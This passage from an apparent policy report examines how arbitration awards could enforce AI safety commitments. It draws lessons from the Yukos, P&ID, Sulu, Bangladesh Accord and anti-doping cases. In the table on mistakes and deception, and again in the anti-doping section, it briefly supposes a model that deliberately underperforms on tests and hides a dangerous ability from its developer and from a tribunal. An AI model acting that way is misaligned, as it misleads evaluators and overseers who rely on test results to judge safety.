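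Such pressure has already achieved little against Russia, even over property with much less strategic value than an advanced AI model. Chabad, a Jewish organisation, won an American judgment in 2010 for the return of religious books and manuscripts that Russia had taken decades earlier. Russia did not hand them over, and in 2013 a judge imposed sanctions of $50,000 a day. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Chabad's case, according to Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Chabad's Suit Against the Russian Federation* (2026).

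Compensation for a lost oil company is still worth having after twelve years, but an order to stop an AI training run is useless once the run has finished, which may take only months. An agreement could require each government to deposit money in a neutral country and waive immunity in writing before its obligations begin, with payment due as soon as the tribunal rules. The winning side would then not have to search for assets, and the losing government would gain much less from delay, though it might still decide that an important model was worth more than its deposit.

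The UniCredit case suggests that a major AI power could also block claims before they are brought. Far more foreign companies have offices, customers and investments in the United States or China than in Russia. Either country could pass a law like Russia's and threaten to penalize a testing institute or cloud provider for taking part in an arbitration abroad. The right to bring a claim should therefore belong to another state or an international body with little property that the defendant could seize.

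Private developers are easier targets than states, partly because many depend on foreign customers. But a government that considered a developer strategically important could protect it as Russia protected RusChemAlliance.

Governments acting together froze about €200 billion of Russian reserves, while the Yukos shareholders have collected less than €2 million. Even the freeze did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine, so similar measures might not stop an AI programme that a major power considered vital. But they would put much more at stake than a private creditor could. The main use of an award against such a power might be to establish that it had broken its promise, so that other governments could agree on sanctions or restrict its access to chips.

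## Nigeria against P&ID: the risk in limiting review

Nigeria nearly had to pay an arbitration award that the winner had obtained by fraud. In 2017 arbitrators ordered it to pay $6.6 billion to Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a little-known company, over a gas contract that neither side had carried out. By October 2023, when an English judge ruled that P&ID had deceived the arbitrators, interest had raised the debt above $11 billion.

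### A gas plant that nobody built

Mr Justice Robin Knowles recounts the dispute in *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd* (2023), a judgment of the High Court of England and Wales. Two Irish businessmen, Michael Quinn and Brendan Cahill, had founded P&ID in the British Virgin Islands. In January 2010 the company signed a 20-page contract with Nigeria, which was burning off gas from its oil fields while chronically short of electricity. Nigeria agreed to supply the gas for 20 years. P&ID agreed to build a processing plant, return most of the gas for use in power stations, and keep the valuable liquids, such as propane and butane. Nigeria never delivered any gas, and P&ID never built the plant.

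P&ID began an arbitration in 2012. The three arbitrators, chaired by the retired British judge Lord Hoffmann, held in 2015 that Nigeria had broken the contract. To calculate damages, they then had to decide whether P&ID would have built the plant if Nigeria had cooperated. Two of the three found that it would have. They relied on a written statement by Quinn, who had since died, about the preparations P&ID had made.

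The majority awarded P&ID the profits it would have earned over 20 years. To turn future profits into a sum payable at once, the majority discounted them by 2.65 percent a year, a risk-free rate. Nigeria had argued for 7 percent, to reflect the risk of investing there. If profits had been the same every year, Nigeria's rate would have cut the award by almost a third. The majority rejected Nigeria's argument when setting the discount rate, but used it to justify charging Nigeria 7 percent interest on the damages.

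Nigeria defended itself badly. Its ministries argued over who should pay the lawyers, its own experts apparently never saw Quinn's statement, and its barrister failed to put important points to P&ID's experts. The two sides had negotiated a settlement of $850 million in 2015, but the president would not approve it because his term was about to end. If he had approved it, the fraud might never have been discovered.

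### What P&ID hid

The judge based his decision on three findings:

- **False evidence.** Quinn told the arbitrators that his statement would explain how the contract came about. He left out that P&ID had bribed Grace Taiga, a government lawyer who worked on it. She received $5,000 about two weeks before the signing, equal to her basic annual salary, and £5,000 two months after it.
- **Payments for silence.** P&ID paid Taiga and her daughter about $4,900 more in 2015 and 2016 so that the arbitrators would not learn of the earlier bribes.
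- **Confidential documents.** P&ID obtained more than 40 of Nigeria's internal legal documents during the arbitration, including advice on its defence and on how much to offer in a settlement. It kept them and used them to check whether Nigeria had discovered the bribery.

Knowles rejected several of Nigeria's other allegations. He found that P&ID had originally meant to perform the contract, and that Nigeria had not proved its own lawyers were corrupt.

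Nigeria relied on section 68 of England's Arbitration Act 1996, which lets a court annul an award that a party obtained by fraud or in a way that offends public policy. The fraud must also have caused "substantial injustice". To decide this, judges generally ask whether the outcome might well have been different without the fraud, not whether the arbitrators reached the right answer. P&ID lost because it had corrupted the arbitration. Its bribery of an official to get the contract would not have been enough on its own, because the arbitrators had the authority to decide what effect the bribery had.

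Quinn had also lied about engineering and finance, telling the arbitrators that 90 percent of the designs were complete and all the money was in place. His account of P&ID's preparations helped persuade the majority that the company would have built the plant. But Knowles did not rely on these lies as a separate ground, because Nigeria had already contested the subject to some extent in the arbitration. A party that suspects a lie, argues against it and loses may therefore find it harder to raise that lie in court than a party that never suspected it.

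### How late the fraud came to light

English law allows 28 days to challenge an award. Nigeria filed its fraud challenge in December 2019, almost three years after the final award, and needed a judge's permission to proceed. It had first learned of payments to Taiga when investigators questioned her that September. Bank records obtained through a New York court in 2020 showed the first bribe. Nigeria did not discover that P&ID had Nigeria's legal documents until P&ID's own solicitors disclosed this in October 2021.

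Meanwhile, an English judge had given P&ID permission to enforce the award, though he suspended enforcement while Nigeria appealed. Some politicians also took P&ID's side. Haynes Boone's *The Naughty List* (2023) reports that Priti Patel, a British home secretary, wrote in a newspaper that Nigeria should pay.

Knowles was "acutely conscious of how readily the outcome could have been different". He thought P&ID might have succeeded if its lawyer had drafted Quinn's statement a little more cautiously and the company had not kept the documents. He called the arbitration "a shell that got nowhere near the truth", although the arbitrators were among the most experienced in the world.

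He asked whether arbitrators should intervene more when a state is plainly failing to defend itself, and whether disputes over so much public money should stay private. Journalists and voters could not see how poorly Nigeria was handling the case. He also stressed the importance of court orders to disclose documents, which had exposed much of the fraud.

### The Sulu award against Malaysia

In February 2022 a single arbitrator in Paris ordered Malaysia to pay $14.92 billion to people claiming to be heirs of the Sultan of Sulu. In 1878 the sultan had granted rights over land in Borneo to explorers who then founded the British North Borneo Company. Proskauer's *French Supreme Court on Track to Annul a US$15 Billion Award* explains that the arbitrator, Gonzalo Stampa, treated the 1878 agreement as a lease. He held that Malaysia had broken it by ending its payments to the heirs, and awarded them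 the value of the rights.

By then the Spanish court that appointed Stampa had annulled his appointment. He had begun the case in Madrid and ruled in May 2020 that he had jurisdiction. After the annulment in June 2021, he moved the arbitration to Paris, according to the Sabah Chief Minister's Department's *Paris Appellate Court's decision vindicates Sabah's stand*. A Spanish criminal court later convicted him of contempt. Free Malaysia Today's *French Supreme Court rejects Sulu heirs' appeal over US$15bil award* (2024) reported that an appeal court confirmed his six-month prison sentence and a one-year ban from working as an arbitrator.

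The heirs lost in France in three stages. In June 2023 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to recognise Stampa's ruling on jurisdiction, and in November 2024 France's highest civil court upheld that refusal. On 9 December 2025 the Paris court annulled the $14.92 billion award. Global Arbitration News' *The Paris Court of Appeal annuls USD 14.92 billion award against Malaysia* (2026) explains that the 1878 agreement referred disputes to the British Consul General in Borneo, an office that no longer existed. The judges considered that office essential to the parties' agreement, so nobody else could arbitrate.

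Focus Malaysia's *French court’s annulment of Sulu claimants’ US$14.9b award marks landmark legal victory* noted that the Sulu heirs could still try one more appeal. But Rostan d’Ancezune, Coleman and Lorenzino wrote in *Paris Court of Appeal sets aside final award* (May 2026) that the ruling had ended the dispute under French law.

### Do courts at the seat provide a second check?

The New York Convention lets courts refuse to enforce an award only on narrow grounds. This stops a loser from rearguing its case abroad, but it also protects awards that are wrong. Defenders of the Convention usually reply that the courts at the seat of arbitration can annul a bad award.

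The defence only just holds up in Nigeria's case. The English court found the fraud, but only after an eight-week trial and with the help of disclosure orders in New York, Cyprus, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. Few debtors could afford that. The parties even disputed which court should supervise the arbitration, because the contract called London the "venue" and Nigeria argued that the seat was in Nigeria, where a court had already annulled the ruling on liability. An English judge decided in 2019 that the seat was England.

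Malaysia's case shows a different weakness. The Spanish court acted within about a year, but Stampa carried on in another country. A French judge then recognised his ruling on jurisdiction, although the Spanish court had in effect annulled it. French law allows this, and Proskauer explains that the first review there is brief and that the judge hears only the winner. The heirs used the ruling to pursue the seizure of three Malaysian diplomatic properties in Paris, but withdrew that effort in 2023, according to the Government of Malaysia. Malaysia needed another two years to get rid of the final award.

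The second check can also come too late. In January 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal let a company enforce an award against Libya and put Libya's annulment case on hold, according to Clyde & Co's *Paris Court of Appeal grants exequatur to final award* (2026). A losing party in that position may have to pay and then try to recover the money.

In both large cases, the courts annulled the award without deciding whether the arbitrators had calculated the damages correctly. Knowles was uneasy about how the P&ID arbitrators had reached $6.6 billion, but he said the merits were not for him to decide. The French judges annulled the Sulu award because Stampa lacked authority, which made his valuation irrelevant. The courts at the seat therefore offer some protection against fraud and missing consent, but very little against an arbitrator's honest mistake.

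### Mistakes and deception in a dispute about AI

Suppose the Californian developer promises the European testing institute not to release any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. The institute claims that a new model could do this, and the developer denies it. The table shows how courts might treat different kinds of failure in the arbitration if they reasoned as Knowles did.

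| What went wrong | Would a court probably intervene? |
|---|---|
| The tribunal saw honest test results and misjudged what the model could do | No. This is an error of fact, which Article V does not cover |
| The developer gave the tribunal results it knew were false, and the institute could not reasonably have found out | Possibly, if the true results might well have changed the outcome |
| The institute had already accused the developer of falsifying the results, and the tribunal rejected the accusation | Less likely, unless important new evidence emerged |
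| The developer kept back damaging results that the tribunal never ordered it to produce | Unclear. Knowles left open whether P&ID would have had a duty to volunteer such evidence |
| The model performed worse on the tests than it was able to, and the developer did not know | Probably not, because neither party was dishonest |

The last row describes a problem specific to AI. Legally, fraud requires a dishonest person. If a model hides an ability from its own developer, the tribunal is misled as badly as it would be by fraud, but a court would probably treat the award as the result of an honest mistake.

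Article V also helps only the developer. If the tribunal wrongly rules against the developer, the developer can resist enforcement wherever the institute seeks it. But if the developer wins by deception, the award dismisses the institute's claim, so a foreign court has nothing to refuse to enforce. The institute's main remedy is to have the award annulled at the seat, and it may have to apply within weeks and without access to the developer's records. The seat's rules on fraud, time limits and disclosure may therefore matter more to the institute than the Convention does.

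### Whether a safety regime needs more review

Letting courts re-examine the technical evidence would correct some mistakes, but it would be slow. Nigeria's challenge took almost four years from filing to judgment. Even a fraud exception gives a determined losing party a way to delay, as Russia showed in the Yukos case. By the time a court ruled on an AI model, its developer might have replaced it several times. Judges would also have to choose between rival experts, and might choose no better than the arbitrators did.

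A single appeal to a second panel of technically qualified arbitrators would be a better compromise. The contract could give that panel 60 days to decide and state that no award becomes binding until the panel has ruled or the time for appeal has passed. Foreign courts would then have only one decision to enforce, and would still review it narrowly. The appeal would add about two months to each contested case, and the second panel could also be wrong.

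Whether two months is acceptable depends on what happens to the model in the meantime. If the developer is allowed to release it, the appeal could be pointless, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The contract should therefore keep the model unreleased until the appeal ends. A developer that turns out to be right would lose revenue, perhaps a lot, and could fairly ask for compensation. A small testing institute could not pay it, so governments or an insurance fund would have to guarantee payment.

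A ruling that a model is safe also needs less finality than a ruling about a debt, because better tests can change the evidence about the model's abilities. The contract could let the institute bring a new claim whenever later tests revealed a dangerous ability that the tribunal had not considered. The developer would have less certainty, but the contract could limit the burden by requiring new evidence rather than a new argument about the old results.

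Most of the remaining protection has to come during the arbitration. The contract could require the developer to preserve its test records and disclose all results on the disputed ability, including unfavourable ones. It could also have the tribunal appoint its own expert to test the model, so that a weak or underfunded claimant would not leave the developer's evidence unchallenged, as Nigeria did with Quinn's. Publishing the award would let outside researchers look for errors, though the tribunal would first have to remove trade secrets and any details that could help someone build a weapon.

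## The Bangladesh factory safety agreement

The Devas, Yukos and P&ID awards all ordered governments to pay money. In 2013, clothing brands and trade unions chose the New York Convention to enforce safety commitments. Their contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), is the closest working precedent for enforcing an AI commitment this way, because it combines independent inspections with binding arbitration and names the Convention as a means of enforcing awards.

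On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, according to the International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026). Brands and unions signed the contract, known as the Accord, three weeks later.

Companies were less willing to sign a binding agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, says that Gap helped to write an earlier binding agreement and then refused to sign it. Gap announced in October 2012 that it would keep relying on its own factory monitoring. Even after the collapse, Gap and Walmart stayed out of the Accord, while H&M, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and Benetton were among the first to join. By 2016 the Accord had more than 200 corporate signatories.

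### How the Accord works

The Accord is a contract between clothing brands and unions, chiefly IndustriALL and UNI, two international federations based in Switzerland. The factories that supply the brands did not sign it. The brands promised to use their orders to make the factories safer, and the unions gained the right to take a brand to arbitration if it broke that promise.

Each brand sorted its Bangladeshi suppliers into three tiers. Tier 1 had to cover at least about 30 percent of the brand's Bangladeshi production, and its factories accepted inspections, repairs and safety training. Tier 2 factories, the brand's other major or long-term suppliers, accepted inspections and repairs. Together, the two tiers had to cover at least 65 percent of production. Tier 3 factories, which had small or occasional orders, received a limited inspection for serious risks. If inspectors found any, the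 brand had to treat the factory like one in Tier 2.

The original Accord then set out these steps:

1. **Inspection.** A committee of brands and unions appoints a chief safety inspector, who may not work for a company, union or factory at the same time. The committee may not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
2. **Publication.** Within two weeks of a visit, the inspector sends a report to the factory's managers, worker representatives and the brands. The public receives it within six weeks, together with any repair plan.
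3. **Repairs.** The brands must require the factory to make the repairs by fixed deadlines. If it has to close for the work, they must require it to keep paying its staff for up to six months.
4. **Money.** The brands must agree commercial terms that let the factory afford the repairs. They can also lend it money, invest in it or pay for the work directly.
5. **Loss of orders.** If the factory does not cooperate, each brand must warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
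6. **Complaint against a brand.** A union that thinks a brand has broken these promises takes the dispute to the steering committee. This has three union members, three company members and a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. It has 21 days to decide by majority vote.
7. **Arbitration.** Either side can appeal to arbitrators, whose award is enforceable in the courts of the brand's home country and, "where applicable", under the New York Convention.

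Under the Accord, a factory that neglects its repairs can therefore lose its customers, and a brand that tolerates the neglect can face arbitration. The brands also pay for the inspections. Under the 2013 contract, each contributed in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

By March 2014, 38 teams of foreign engineers were inspecting factories with Bangladeshi colleagues, according to Claims Journal's *Inspections on Track for 1,500 Bangladesh Factories* (2014). The factories received two weeks' notice, which was enough time for an owner to unlock a fire exit but hardly enough to replace the columns of an overloaded building.

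### Two claims against fashion brands

In July and October 2016, IndustriALL and UNI began arbitrations against two global fashion brands. They alleged that neither brand had made its suppliers complete repairs on time or agreed terms that made the repairs affordable. The unions wanted the brands to pay into an escrow account, held by a neutral party, to cover repairs at hundreds of factories. They also asked for hazard pay for the workers. Both brands denied breaking the Accord.

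The arbitration clause was poorly drafted. Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, pointed out in the week of the signing that it specified no seat, governing law or proper set of arbitration rules. It referred instead to the UNCITRAL Model Law, which is a template for national legislation. Alford also thought that foreign courts would probably enforce only an arbitral award, not a decision by the steering committee. A party that won before the committee might therefore still need to go to arbitration to get an enforceable award.

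These gaps soon caused trouble. Each side chose one arbitrator, but they could not agree on a chair, and the clause did not say who should choose one. Levine and Ambast (2020), in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, explain that the parties solved most of these problems by agreement. They adopted UNCITRAL's arbitration rules, made The Hague the seat, and had the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body there, appoint the chair. They never settled which country's law governed the Accord. The unions argued for Dutch law and the brands for Bangladeshi law.

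The brands chose to cooperate. They maintained that defects in the clause might make it unworkable, but agreed to arbitrate "for the purposes of the current dispute only", according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). A more obstructive company could have contested every gap in the clause, then argued in its home court that it had never validly agreed to arbitrate.

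### The tied vote

The brands objected that the unions had come to arbitration too early. They argued that the Accord allowed an appeal only against a decision by the steering committee, and that a decision required a majority. The committee had been unable to reach a decision on either complaint. In the second case, its three union members found that the complaint had merit, its three company members disagreed, and the ILO chair did not break the tie.

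In September 2017 the arbitrators rejected this argument. Wolters Kluwer's *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* quotes their reasoning. They reasoned that, on the brands' reading, a union member of the committee would have had to vote against the union's own complaint to create a majority the union could then appeal. They concluded that the signatories could not have intended "that kind of gamesmanship", or meant to allow an appeal after a defeat but not after a tie.

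The arbitrators also held that they could examine the facts and the law for themselves. Alford had worried that the word "appealed" might restrict them to correcting the committee's errors. That would have been a serious limit, because the committee had only 21 days and no formal procedure for evidence.

Although the committee deadlocked on the complaints, it did agree that a brand was responsible for repairs at any factory on its active list within 30 days of the inspection. This applied even if the brand had bought through an importer or agent. An AI commitment would need a similar rule for developers that train or sell models through subsidiaries and contractors.

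### Secrecy

The unions wanted to publish the brands' names and most of the case documents, but the brands wanted to keep even the existence of the arbitrations secret because disclosure could irreparably damage their reputations. The arbitrators recognised a "genuine public interest" in a contract that protected more than two million workers. But the Accord itself kept the links between brands and particular factories confidential, which the arbitrators took as a sign that the brands deserved some protection.

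The arbitrators allowed basic information and their own orders to be published, with anything that could identify the brands removed. This let lawyers learn how the arbitrators interpreted the Accord without telling shoppers which companies the unions had accused. The compromise may have helped to keep brands in the programme, but it also removed much of the public pressure that a claim could have created.

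### Settlement without an award

Calculating what each brand owed would have been a large task because hundreds of factories were involved. The unions proposed that the arbitrators set one overall sum for each brand, from which factories and workers could later claim their shares. The brands wanted a ruling on whether they were liable before anyone discussed amounts. The arbitrators asked both sides to address the method of calculation but not to propose a figure.

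They never had to choose a method, because both brands settled. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) gives the dates. On 7 November 2017 the arbitrators ordered the parties to hand over documents by 21 November. Two days after that deadline, the first brand and the unions suspended their case to negotiate, and on 15 December they settled. The second brand settled on 18 January 2018, eight days after another order about documents and less than two months before the month set for the hearing. The negotiations were private, but the timing suggests that the brands may have preferred settling to disclosing more records.

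One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million for repairs. The unions described this as one of the largest payments a brand had made to remedy dangers in its supply chain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*. The parties suspended both cases, and either side could restart them after 15 May 2018. This gave the unions some protection if a brand failed to pay. The arbitrators closed the cases in July at the parties' request.

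The parties in the first case could have asked the arbitrators to record their settlement as an award, but they did not. The second case also ended without an award, so no national court has had to enforce an Accord award under the New York Convention. The possibility of enforcement may have influenced the settlements, but nobody knows how courts would have treated the flawed clause, or whether they would all have considered the contract commercial.

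### Newer arbitration rules

When the brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, they corrected its worst defects. Levine and Ambast report that the new contract specified Dutch law, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and a seat in The Hague. Cost remained a problem. The unions had to deposit €150,000 for the arbitrators and the administration of the two cases, and also pay lawyers and experts. UNI's head, Christy Hoffman, later called the process "simply too expensive and onerous", according to UNI Global Union's *GS Hoffman addresses international labour relations body about new rules* (2024). Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020) makes a similar complaint and offers replacement clauses.

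UNI and IndustriALL then developed their own procedure, the International Accord's *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2021). The table compares that procedure with what happened in the first two cases.

| Point | The 2016 cases | The 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators | Three | One, unless the parties agree on more |
| Time to complete the tribunal | Almost seven months in the first case | About a month |
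| Time to an outcome | 15 to 17 months, by settlement | Final award within 180 days, unless extended |
| Names of the parties | Brands' names secret | Public, with exceptions for safety and confidential information |
| Status under the Convention | Awards subject to the Convention "where applicable"; nothing on whether disputes are commercial | Parties agree that the dispute is commercial |
| Disobedience | Not addressed in the clause | Arbitrators may set penalties for ignoring their orders |

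The estimate of a month comes from a *Timeline* (2021) for a draft of the rules.

The parties agreed that their disputes are commercial to try to get around the commercial reservation. Courts would still apply their own law to decide whether a dispute is commercial, so the contract's close connection with clothing orders would probably matter more than the parties' description.

Other provisions would suit disputes over AI. If a party refuses to produce documents, the arbitrators may assume that the documents would have damaged its case, or make it prove that it kept its promise. This would help when a developer holds nearly all the evidence. Arbitrators can also make urgent orders to prevent harm, and may issue these as awards, which might make them easier to enforce abroad.

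The new procedure has probably been used rarely or never, since Hoffman's 2024 account mentions only the two earlier cases. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* (2021) describes the streamlined arbitration in the 2021 Accord as optional and notes that the contract still protects the link between brands and factories. It is therefore uncertain how much an arbitrator would publish, even though the new rules favor openness.

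### What the inspections have achieved

The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), a non-profit body in Bangladesh, took over the inspections in June 2020. According to Just Style, the Accord's own office had been able to stay for a final 281-day transition period only after reaching a deal with the garment manufacturers' association. Inspectors need access to buildings in Bangladesh even if a European brand signs the contract in Geneva, and local industry had enough influence to affect who carried out the inspections.

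By the end of September 2026, the programme had carried out 76,804 inspections and covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. RSC's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 safety problems at the factories covered in June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81 percent of them, and factories said another 7 percent were ready for checking.

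Work on some hazards was slower than that average. The lowest of the separate rates for fire, electrical and structural safety was 52 percent. The rate for boilers, which inspectors began to check later, was only 13 percent, although factories reported that 73 percent of boiler problems were repaired or ready to check. The most dangerous boilers received more attention. Of the 641 with critical defects, inspectors had confirmed repairs to 51 percent, and the rest were shut down temporarily or permanently.

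The overall rate was already 80 percent across more than 1,600 factories in November 2017, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. Only 120 factories had finished all the repairs from their first inspection by then. The similar figure for 2026 does not mean that work stopped, because follow-up inspections have added 60,413 problems to the current total, the group of factories has changed, and the Accord revised its method of calculation in January 2026. By August 2025, 649 of 1,891 factories had received a letter of recognition, according to RSC's *Monthly Report August 2025* (2025).

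These are the programme's own figures, and they count repairs rather than deaths or injuries. A factory with a new fire door is presumably safer, but measuring the Accord's effect would require comparing its factories with similar ones outside it. Bangladesh also had a national plan for fire safety in the same period, which could account for some of the improvement.

The Accord also does not directly protect workers whose factories do not supply its members. In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka killed at least 16 people. The International Accord's *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims* (2025) states that, to the organisers' knowledge, no signatory had listed the premises as a supplier. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the most careless developers did not sign.

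### Did arbitration make the difference?

Arbitration was probably not the main direct cause of the repairs. The programme had reached its 80 percent rate before either brand settled. The $2.3 million payment, spread evenly over 1,600 factories, would have come to about $1,400 each, too little to pay for much structural work.

The threat of losing orders could reach far more factories. It was also stronger than a threat from a single buyer, because every signatory had promised to drop a supplier that refused to cooperate. The programme added to the pressure by publishing inspection reports and a list of suppliers that had failed to comply. Other customers could then see which factories were unsafe, though the brands' own conduct was much less visible.

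Arbitration mattered most for the commitments that were hidden from public view. A brand could save money by continuing to buy from an unsafe factory or refusing to help pay for repairs, and the public would probably never find out, but the unions could at least bring a claim. Brands' lawyers took that risk seriously. The Fashion Law quotes lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills who warned companies about the "potentially far-reaching impact" of signing. This is some evidence of deterrence, though it does not show how many brands changed their behaviour.

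Companies have joined despite the risk of arbitration. More than 180 brands signed the 2018 Accord within months. The programme has since grown into the International Accord, which has separate contracts for Bangladesh and Pakistan. In September 2026 it reached 300 signatories from 26 countries, and these companies together buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to the International Accord (2026). Supporters can fairly say that companies will accept an enforceable safety promise. A sceptic could reply that signing is easy when unions have brought only two known cases in 13 years, both settled confidentially.

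Companies can also leave when their contracts expire. The Pakistan agreement, which began in 2023, came up for renewal at the start of 2026. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported in February that more than 100 brands had signed again, but that four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, did not intend to. IndustriALL called this "completely unacceptable". Arbitration cannot make these companies renew, because a tribunal can enforce only the promises a company has made.

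The current Bangladesh contract expires on 31 December 2026 unless the parties renew it, according to the International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026). The wider International Accord and the Pakistan agreement renew automatically for three years unless a party gives 90 days' notice. Automatic renewal is a better model for AI, because a developer would have to announce that it was leaving instead of letting its promise lapse.

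### How AI differs from clothing

Building defects are often visible. An engineer can photograph a crack or test an alarm, and another can return later to check the repair. Dangerous abilities in an AI model are harder to find, and further training might hide one without removing it. Two weeks' notice would also help a dishonest developer far more than a dishonest factory owner, because the developer could show the inspectors a different model.

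An inspector can check some AI commitments, much as they can check a fire door. They can see whether a developer stores its model weights on a secure system, ran a promised test before release, or kept the records it agreed to keep. The Accord's method suits these promises better than a general promise that a model will be safe, but inspectors would have to return often because a developer can change a model much faster than an owner can change a building.

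Clothing brands also have considerable power over their suppliers. They can choose among hundreds of factories that make similar products, and a factory that loses several large customers may have to close. In AI, a few developers sell the most capable models to very many customers. A company that stopped buying from one of them would lose a useful product and barely affect the developer's income. Cloud providers, chip suppliers and large government customers have more influence, but they would need to act together, as the brands do, to stop a developer from moving to another supplier or customer.

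The unions' role is the hardest part of the Accord to reproduce in an AI agreement. The unions represented people whose lives depended on the repairs, and as signatories they had a clear right to bring a claim. They also had seats on the steering committee, access to inspection reports and enough money to start two expensive cases. An unsafe AI model could harm anyone, and most people do not belong to an organisation that could sign a contract on their behalf. A developer's employees know more about its conduct than outsiders, but they may be reluctant to bring a claim against their employer. A testing institute or consumer group could take the unions' place only if the agreement gave it the same right to bring a claim, similar access to evidence and an income that the developer could not cut off.

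## Anti-doping: testing, arbitration and Russia's state programme

Clothing brands could stay out of the Bangladesh Accord, and some did. Athletes have much less choice, because anyone who wants to compete internationally must agree to drug tests and arbitration. A ban on doping, like many AI commitments, also depends on technical tests, because nobody can see a breach just by looking.

### Who makes and applies the rules

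The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sports bodies and governments jointly fund, writes the World Anti-Doping Code. The Code's signatories include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the federations that govern each sport worldwide, and national anti-doping agencies. Governments do not sign the Code, but most have promised in a separate treaty to support it. Russia ratified that treaty in 2006, according to *All Russian antidoping rules with changes dated 17 January 2019* (2019). Athletes accept the Code when they join a federation or enter its events.

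WADA also issues eight International Standards that signatories must follow, including a yearly list of banned substances and methods (World Rugby, *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List*, 2025). Laboratories need WADA accreditation to test samples.

Appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, which is an arbitral institution despite its name. The seat of its arbitrations is always Lausanne, even when the arbitrators hear a case in Beijing, so its awards count as Swiss awards under the New York Convention. A player who wins unpaid wages at CAS can enforce the award abroad like any other arbitral award. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court can set aside a CAS award only on a few grounds.

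A doping ban rarely needs to be enforced through the Convention. If CAS bans a runner, race organisers turn the runner away without needing a court order. The Code obliges its signatories to respect each other's bans, so the runner cannot avoid the ban simply by moving to another country or sport.

### From sample to sanction

An athlete who gives a urine sample divides it between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. The laboratory tests the A sample without knowing whose it is. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can ask for a test of the B sample and attend the opening of the bottle. If the second result does not confirm the first, the case based on that test fails.

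The agency bringing the case must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A confirmed laboratory result normally meets it, because the Code presumes that accredited laboratories follow the correct procedures. The athlete can rebut that presumption by identifying a mistake that could have caused the result.

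The Code also imposes strict liability, which means the agency does not have to show that the athlete took the drug deliberately, carelessly or knowingly. Intention mainly affects the length of the ban. For steroids and many other substances, the usual ban is four years unless the athlete proves that the violation was unintentional. An athlete who proves they had no fault at all can avoid a ban.

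The case of Kamila Valieva, a Russian figure skater, shows how these rules work and how long it can take to apply them. Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, took a sample from her on 25 December 2021, when she was 15. More than six weeks later, a laboratory in Stockholm reported that the sample contained trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. By then she was competing at the Winter Olympics in Beijing.

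RUSADA suspended her, but its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension after a hearing on 9 February. WADA announced that it would appeal to CAS, and arbitrators at the Games ruled within days that she could keep skating. The arbitrators took the laboratory's slow analysis into account, according to *The ROC official statement* from the Russian Olympic Committee.

A RUSADA tribunal later decided that Valieva was not at fault. WADA appealed again, and in January 2024 CAS banned her for four years from the date of the sample, because she had not proved that the violation was unintentional. Russia lost the team gold medal as a result. WADA acknowledged the other skaters' frustration and said it had pushed for a faster resolution at every stage, including the proceedings in Russia.

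WADA's right of appeal was essential because the Russian panels twice ruled in favour of a Russian star athlete. An AI agreement that left the first decision to national regulators would need to give an outside body a similar right, or a government could clear its own developers.

Strict liability would also be useful. If a model hid a dangerous ability from its developer, the developer would still have broken its promise, and nobody would have to prove what its staff knew. The developer could also deposit a sealed copy of each model it submitted for testing, so that a second laboratory could repeat a disputed test on the same model, much as it would test a B sample. Neither rule would make the test more reliable.

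### How Russia corrupted the evidence

Drug testing works only if the urine in the bottle belongs to the athlete and the laboratory reports what it finds. WADA (2021) describes a centralised scheme, running from at least 2011 to 2015, in which Russian officials interfered with both. The WADA-accredited laboratory in Moscow reported positive samples as clean. Because another laboratory might later retest the stored bottles, officials also replaced incriminating urine with clean urine. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall to Russia's security service, whose officers had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps.

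Insiders exposed the scheme. In December 2014 the runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaly Stepanov, a former RUSADA employee, described widespread doping in Russian athletics on German television. After an investigation, WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code in November 2015, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA upholds non-compliance status of RUSADA*. Grigory Rodchenkov, the Moscow laboratory's former director, then revealed how officials had swapped the urine samples. Two reports for WADA by the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren confirmed the main allegations in 2016.

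Those reports did not provide enough evidence to punish every athlete who had benefited. To do that, WADA needed the laboratory's database, which held the testing machines' original results and was controlled by the Russian authorities. WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that Russia handed over the data by the end of the year. Russia missed the deadline and delivered a copy in January 2019, but WADA left RUSADA's status unchanged. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA Executive Committee Decision* criticised a system that "holds athletes strictly accountable but allows states to corrupt the Olympic Games".

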